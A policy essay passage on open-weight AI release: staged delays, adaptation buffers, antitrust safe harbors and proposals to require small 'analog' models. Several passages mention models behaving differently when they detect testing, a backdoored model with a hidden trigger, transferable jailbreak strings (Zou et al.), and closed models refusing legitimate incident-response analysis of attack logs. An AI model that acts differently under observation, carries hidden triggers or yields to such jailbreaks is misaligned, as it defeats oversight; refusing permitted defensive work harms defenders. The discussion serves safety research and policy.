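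Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, governments could use it to train the operators of power grids and water systems, build better defensive tools and plan how to recover from a big attack. In biology, they could screen orders for DNA, stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks earlier and invest in drugs that work against many viruses. Toner credits Batalis (2024) for several of the biological measures.

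Developers can lengthen a buffer by waiting before they release open equivalents of the best closed models, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that preparations start sooner. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. The argument covers only deliberate misuse. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

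The software industry has long used a similar delay. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and give it time to write a fix before they publish. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied this to a whole model in 2026 by giving trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws. Software flaws are easier to handle this way than models are, because a fix removes the flaw, while a published model can keep finding new ones.

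### Six months for software and for vaccines

How long a delay needs to be depends on what defenders must do in that time. Suppose a closed model with dangerous abilities in both hacking and biology appears on 1 January, and its developer gives defenders access the same day. Without a planned delay, an equally capable open-weight model would appear on 1 July. That six-month gap is within the range of recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

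Defenders use the closed model to find a serious flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations run, and a fix is ready on 31 January. According to a figure quoted on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, half of a group of critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting were still unpatched 55 days after a fix came out. The table uses this as a rough guide to how fast fixes spread, and assumes that half of the organisations still without the fix install it every 55 days. It also assumes that a vaccine takes 18 months to develop, test and produce.

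| Open weights come out | Organisations still exposed | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July, with no planned delay | About 1,500 | 12 months away |
| 15 July, after a two-week delay | 1,250 | 11½ months away |
| 1 January, after a six-month delay | About 150 | 6 months away |
| The following 1 July, after a one-year delay | About 15 | Ready |

For software, the existing gap provides most of the protection, and even two more weeks protect about 240 organisations. The later rows are probably too optimistic, because some old systems never get fixed. The vaccine needs a delay of at least a year, because it protects nobody until it is finished, whereas a software fix protects each organisation that installs it.

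Even the one-year delay is long enough for a vaccine only if scientists know on 1 January which virus to work on. If an attacker modifies a virus, scientists may find out only when people fall ill, and the delay will not have helped them develop a vaccine against it. In biology, it therefore makes more sense to use the time for measures that work whatever the virus is, such as DNA screening and stockpiles of masks. Some of these could be in place within six months.

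Attackers may also get the ability before the planned release, by stealing the weights or using another model. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before either happens:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the defenders' head start in years, μ is the rate at which they finish their work, and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. If attackers need a year on average, λ is 1. If defenders need three months on average, μ is 4, and a six-month head start gives them a 73% chance of finishing in time. If they need 18 months on average, their chance is only 23%. Even if the developer never published the weights, the chances would rise only to 80% and 40%, because attackers would keep looking for a substitute. The formula overstates the chances for vaccines, since it treats them as no less likely to be ready in the first week than in any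 later week.

By this measure, Z.ai's two weeks were useful for testing GLM-5.3 but gave defenders little time. With its announcement, the company published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Even if every fix had been ready that day and had spread at the rate in the example, only about 16% of users would have installed it by the time the weights came out. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* observes that since April 2026, AI has greatly sped up finding flaws but not fixing them. Funding the volunteers who maintain open-source software might therefore help more than delaying the weights another two weeks.

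### What monitored use can miss

Monitored access shows a developer how people behave when they know they can be watched. A careful attacker would wait for the weights to be released. The provider's filters may also block the most revealing experiments, so six months without incident on a monitored service is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

Hosted fine-tuning narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Tse and colleagues list other ways to alter published weights, including editing them, merging two models and interfering with the model's calculations as it runs. They want auditors to have the weights and to treat worst-case testing as a necessary step before publication. Thinking Machines would also give some researchers the weights. The objection is therefore strong against a scheme that relies on monitored use alone, but none of the three does.

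Monitored use is still useful because it reveals problems that testers didn't think of, including accidents. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Ordinary use has fewer signs of a test, so monitoring it can also reveal behaviour that testing misses.

### When a rival publishes first

A developer can delay only its own model. Özcan and colleagues give an example from May 2025, when Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help with biological and similar weapons. That month, DeepSeek published an updated version of its open-weight model R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general capability. The index doesn't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but nobody had a common test to check this.

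Withholding a model can hurt defenders more than attackers. In Commey's illustrative baseline, a skilled attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, through theft, distillation or a foreign release. A typical defender has a 50% chance, because a hospital can't steal a model or hire people to get around a ban. But unskilled attackers have fewer alternatives than either and may gain the most from publication, so Commey doesn't conclude that developers should always publish. Commey compares four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards does best in 44% of them, and giving defenders a head start does best in 31%. These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities.

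The value of a delay therefore depends on how soon another developer will publish an equally capable model. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, Kimi K3's weights were already public and the two models had tied on a general index, so the delay withheld little general ability. It made more sense as a way to withhold hacking ability, because Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to hack.

Developers could make their delays more effective by agreeing on the same thresholds. It helps that a leading Chinese company has now co-written a framework that recommends suspending some releases. But the framework doesn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, and a company that breaks such an agreement gets the customers who don't want to wait.

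### Permanently behind

A more basic objection is that planned delays would keep power with closed developers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that companies are getting into the habit of openly releasing only models that lag behind their best closed ones. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the stronger GPT-5. The essay calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies must automate their work but "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

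The essay recommends allowing powerful open models by default and restricting one only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Many of those measures don't involve the model. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and DNA suppliers can check their customers.

Toner would reply that a buffer is temporary: the developer holds back an ability while others prepare, and then everyone gets it. This is a good answer for anyone who needs a particular ability, such as a clinic that wants a model to summarise patient records. It is a worse one for a company that competes with users of the newest closed models. With a constant six-month lag, the company would eventually get every ability but always be six months behind. If progress sped up, the same lag would put it at a greater disadvantage.

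Access through a service doesn't solve this, because the provider can still refuse or withdraw it. During its breach in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards rejected requests that contained real attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* warns more generally that restricting open models could weaken cybersecurity. A staged scheme could avoid some of the harm by giving hospitals and other important defenders their own secured copies early, though each copy adds to the risk of a leak.

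Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. In August 2025, it could still argue that the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage. Closed models can now find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems, which strengthens the cybersecurity case for delaying release.

The two sides are closer on testing than the word "feudalism" suggests. The essay accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and document their decision. The two sides mainly disagree about what to do when the results are unclear. The essay would let the developer publish unless someone shows that the risk is unacceptable, while a staged scheme would make it wait until it can show that the risk is acceptable. Waiting seems right when a danger could kill many people and defenders can reduce it within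 a known time. It is harder to justify when nobody has said what they will do with the delay.

### Turning voluntary stages into oversight

Developers are poor judges of how long to wait before widening access to a model. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from delay, while one that wants to undercut its rivals gains by releasing sooner. To turn staged release into oversight, a government would have to take some of these decisions away from developers.

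A mandatory staged-release scheme could start by setting the thresholds that the voluntary schemes leave vague. Before the developer tests a model, officials would specify for each danger which test results allow the model to move to the next stage and which stop it. The rules would apply to any company whose model reaches a given level of ability. Government testers would need the weights, since they cannot properly test modified versions through a hosted service.

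Someone outside the company would also need the power to keep a model at its current stage. To prevent a temporary delay from becoming a permanent ban, the law could set a deadline. Suppose a developer gives notice on 1 March that it wants to publish a model's weights. Officials have until 30 April to report a specific danger, and if they report none, the company may publish on 1 May. If they report one, they can hold the model for 90 days, and can renew the hold only if they produce new evidence and show what defenders have done. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work similarly, but only for an imminent catastrophe and without requiring anyone to make use of the delay. A government could also offer legal protection to developers that agree to a publication date.

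Using the defenders' head start well may be harder than creating it. Commey suggests tying it to concrete results, such as tested patches and protection for widely used open-source components. Officials would have to pay for some of this work and decide who gets early access. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, accepts that a six-month lag could give defenders time to prepare, but says the catch is who counts as a defender. If only large American companies qualify, a small hospital in Portugal will get no head start.

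These powers would have drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is much easier to control than a computer file. That is a strong argument against trying to keep an AI ability scarce forever, but a weaker one against holding back a handful of models for a few months, because officials can enforce that hold against the developer before any copies exist.

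Such a hold would still bind only the companies a government can regulate. If a foreign developer published an equally capable model in the meantime, officials would have to review the hold quickly.

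## Openness as a condition: proposals that require or reward open releases

A staged-release law could let a government hold a model back, but not force a company to publish one it would rather sell as a closed service. The EU's AI Act rewards open-source developers, but only by exempting them from some paperwork. Two proposals go further. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposes protecting developers from antitrust law if they publish weights on a schedule. Researchers at the AI company Martian propose requiring every frontier developer to publish a small model trained in much the same way as its large one.

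### Antitrust law and cooperation on security

Antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate. Felstead (2025) lists restricting output, dividing markets and sharing information as possible problems for AI developers, even when their aim is safety.

A group that wants to copy American models through distillation can spread its requests across several companies, so each company sees only part of the pattern. Comparing account details and network addresses would help the companies detect this. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

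In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to remove this obstacle. It would create a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. Companies could share information and help one another against six kinds of risk, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and the loss of human control over a model. They could also agree to delay a release if they told the Justice Department first. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. The safeguards described in a Just Security article do not include a duty to publish weights. The article's writers advised the bill's sponsors and support the bill.

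### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) would require open releases from companies that use a safe harbor to cooperate against theft and distillation of frontier models. Each company would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. These releases would give the public more competition among models below the frontier.

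The institute thinks businesses choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights irregularly, which makes it hard to plan a product around them. Yam News' *抗衡中國開源AI影響力* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. It also cites CAISI tests in which attackers were 12 times as likely to hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's models as agents built on leading American ones. Regular American releases could therefore make ordinary businesses safer. They would do less to stop criminals, who can retrain an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

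### How publication lowers prices

Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough servers can sell access to it. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition among these companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens to run, and its developer charges $10 per million while the model is closed. After the developer publishes the weights, one host offers the model for $6, another for $4, and the price settles at about $2.50.

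Customers who stay with closed models benefit too because, as Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI*, open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". If a newer closed model is worth $3 more per million tokens to a customer than an older open model priced at $2.50, its developer can't charge that customer more than $5.50, because above that price the older model is the better deal.

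Actual prices are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Some of the difference may come from lower running costs, and some from developers accepting lower profits. A better test would compare a single model's price before and after its developer published the weights.

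The price in this example covers computing but not training. A host that paid nothing for the model can undercut the developer that spent $200 million training it. Unless the developer has another source of income, it must recover that money before publishing the weights, so the permitted delay may be the most important term in the exchange.

### How old and how capable the published model may be

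Suppose a company launches the best closed model in the world, and its monthly profit from the model falls by 15% each month as newer models replace it. The best Chinese open-weight model is always four months behind the best closed one.

| When the company publishes the weights | Share of the closed model's profit already earned | Compared with the best Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months after launch | 39% | 1 month ahead |
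| 6 months after launch | 62% | 2 months behind |
| 12 months after launch | 86% | 8 months behind |
| 18 months after launch | 95% | 14 months behind |

The developer would probably accept a delay of a year or more, but by then its model would be well behind the Chinese one. Some businesses might still prefer it because they trust an American supplier or know when the next version will arrive. Businesses that care mainly about price and ability would have little reason to switch. A three-month delay would make the model more competitive with the Chinese one, but would cost the developer most of its profit.

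The law would also need to define "capable". Otherwise a company could meet every deadline with a weak model and keep its stronger ones closed. It could require each release to match what the company's best closed model could do a year earlier. The company could then publish a different model from the one it sells, perhaps one trained without dangerous biology data.

Who qualifies matters most for small companies. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect them as well as large developers, so attaching the exchange to it could force a start-up to give away its only product. A revenue threshold, like the $500 million one in the state laws, would avoid this.

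### Evaluation on a schedule

A publication date puts pressure on whoever evaluates the model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises another proposal for this reason, which would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers release them anyway if it didn't finish in time. CAISI's capacity would therefore limit how strong the check could be.

The Manhattan Institute's exchange avoids this problem because a model has to pass an evaluation first. But if evaluators were slow, businesses couldn't rely on the schedule, the main thing the exchange offers them. Few evaluators have much practice. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Only one family met all four of their standards for evaluating open weights,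 and most met none.

The developer might not want its model to pass. If a failed model stayed closed and the company kept its antitrust protection, a company that earns its money from closed models would get that protection without having to publish its weights. The pressure to pass a model would come instead from officials who want to compete with China and from businesses waiting for the weights. As models improved and more of them failed, the duty to publish could end up applying to few or no new models, even if no one repealed it.

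Congress could prevent this by requiring any company whose model fails the evaluation to publish the most capable version that passes. If a model due for release on 1 June could guide a novice through making a virus, the company might have until 1 September to remove that ability or publish an older model. This would give the company a reason to develop safer versions early. Someone other than the company should choose the evaluator, who should have the weights months before the release date for worst-case testing.

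### Whether developers would accept

For Meta, OpenAI and Google, which already publish some weights, the promise might be a small concession. Anthropic had published none when Masnick wrote about it in July 2026, and Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, does not offer to publish any. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. If they made the promise, they would have to explain to investors why they had agreed to give away a model that still earned money.

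Developers also have little reason to promise openness in exchange for protection they might get without it. The Schiff–Banks bill would provide that protection without requiring the promise. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes another bill that would bring companies together on cyber defence. So the exchange has a chance only if Congress attaches the condition before it grants the protection.

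Attaching an open-release condition to the safe harbor could weaken the cooperation that the safe harbor is meant to allow. If four of the five leading developers accept the condition and the fifth refuses, the four can compare suspicious accounts, but a company that wants to distil an American model can use the fifth developer's. Just Security makes a related point that limiting a model's release helps little if a comparable model is easy to get elsewhere. It is also hard to justify making companies give away software before they may warn each other about an attack.

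A defender of the exchange could reply that an exemption from competition law is a privilege, and that customers should get something in return. This is a good argument when companies agree to delay their releases, which takes choices away from customers, but a poor one when they only share lists of fraudulent accounts. Congress could let every developer share information freely and require open releases only from those that want to coordinate delays. Joining would then require less of companies like Anthropic, though fewer weights would be released.

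Enforcing the promise is similarly difficult. If the penalty for breaking it is losing the protection, a company could claim the safe harbor in January, cooperate with its rivals all year, and withdraw in December, just before its first release was due. Congress could prevent this by requiring the first release before the protection starts. Officials might still hesitate to punish a company later, because expelling it would also end its cooperation on security.

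### Whether published models make distillation easier

According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading developers keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. Publishing the weights removes the usual defences and lets anyone copying the model see the probability it assigned to each possible next word, which closed services often hide.

Someone who only wants a published model's abilities can download it instead of distilling it. Distillation is useful mainly for moving those abilities into another model, such as a smaller one. The developer worries more about its newest closed model, and a year-old release reveals nothing the newer model has learned since. The old release would help a rival that is more than a year behind, but Chinese developers are closer than that. The fear of distillation is therefore a good reason to keep recent models closed and a weaker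 one for old models, unless the old model reveals training methods the company still uses.

### Small models for outsiders to study

The second proposal is aimed at research more than prices. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any company releasing a frontier model must also publish an "analog" model with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data, with a similar design, and then distil the large model into it. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the analog would have 14 billion to 140 billion.

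The company would have one to three months after launching the large model to publish the analog's weights under a licence that allows wide use. It would also have to supply its training scripts, or equivalent documentation, and a general description of the data. Before publishing, it would check that the analog did not help people misuse or copy the large model. Regulators could fine a company that failed to comply, or suspend its future releases. The scheme would be voluntary in the first year and compulsory afterwards.

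Its value depends on whether a discovery about the small model also holds for the large one. The best evidence comes from steering vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Oozeer, a co-author of the proposal, and colleagues studied a model with 0.5 billion parameters that misbehaved whenever it saw a hidden trigger. They made a vector that suppressed the misbehaviour and translated it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In those models, the trigger worked nearly every time without the vector and less than 5% of the time with it. Lee and colleagues moved vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model. Both experiments used less than $80 of computing.

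These results are encouraging, but the larger model in each test had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller one, whereas a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog. Kimi K3 is also about 350 times as large as the largest model tested.

Upadhyay and colleagues cite one larger-scale experiment, in which OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model. They report that this recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance. Burns and colleagues, who ran the experiment in 2023, described a more modest result, with GPT-4 reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The experiment tested whether a weak model can teach a strong one, not whether both have the same faults.

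Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some faults may not appear in the small model at all. A small model that is too weak to break out of a test environment can't show whether the large model would do so. Outsiders would also have to ask the developer to test any repair on the large model, because its weights would still be secret. A law could require the developer to run the test within 30 days and publish the result, which would bring independent research closer to oversight.

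Attacks can carry over from an open model to a closed one, as repairs can. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that made Vicuna, a small open-weight model, ignore its safeguards. Many of the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suspected that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. An analog model would be much more closely related to the closed model than Vicuna was, so it would be more useful for developing attacks. Defenders could also test attacks on it, and the developer could fix the closed model.

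The proposal is also inconsistent about how much the analog could do. It cites research suggesting that companies can shrink very large models with less than a 2% loss of ability, but elsewhere argues that analogs would be too limited to be dangerous or to compete with the original. If the first claim held for a frontier model, the analog would need the same worst-case testing as any other powerful open-weight model, and it would take many of the developer's customers.

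### The cost of an analog model

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including three years of hosting, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This looks too low, because training a model with 0.5% to 5% of a frontier model's parameters on the same data normally takes roughly 0.5% to 5% of the computing, or $500,000 to $5 million for a $100 million training run. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that shared data and equipment would reduce the cost. A company that can train a frontier model can afford even the higher figure, so cost is a weak objection to the plan.

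The legal basis is less certain. They suggest enforcing the duty in the United States through export control law, which is an unusual way to make a company publish something. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to compensate a company for disclosing its trade secrets, but not if the company knew the disclosure terms when it submitted them in exchange for permission to sell its product. A voluntary exchange, like the one the Manhattan Institute proposes, would be easier to defend in court than an order to publish.

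### What the public would get

People who want open weights want different things from them, and the two proposals would satisfy different people.

| What people want | A full-size model published after a year | A small analog of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Yes, for work that doesn't need the newest model | Yes, for simpler work |
| A copy that nobody can withdraw | Yes | Yes |
| Research on the models now in use | Limited, because newer models may behave differently | Yes, as far as findings carry over |
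| Defence against attackers with the newest open-weight models | Weak | Weak |
| A chance to compete with closed developers | At a year's disadvantage | Very little |

An older model is enough for many buyers. Mozilla estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about four months after closed models can, and that both can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. Both proposals would let users own a model in this way, although it would be older or smaller than the ones the developer sells.

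Neither would satisfy companies that want to build the best products, or the signatories of the July letter that Microsoft (2026) published, who want defenders to have models as capable as their attackers'. If criminals can download a Chinese model four months behind the frontier, an American model a year behind is little help to a hospital, which would use the Chinese model or pay for a closed one.

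Some researchers also want more than the weights. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues, according to the institute, that open weights only answer the question "Can I run this?", while people need the rest of the recipe to trust a model and build on it. The analog proposal includes some of this, in the form of training scripts and a description of the data. A regulator could ask for the same documents with each scheduled release, which might be more useful to a university than getting the weights a few months earlier.
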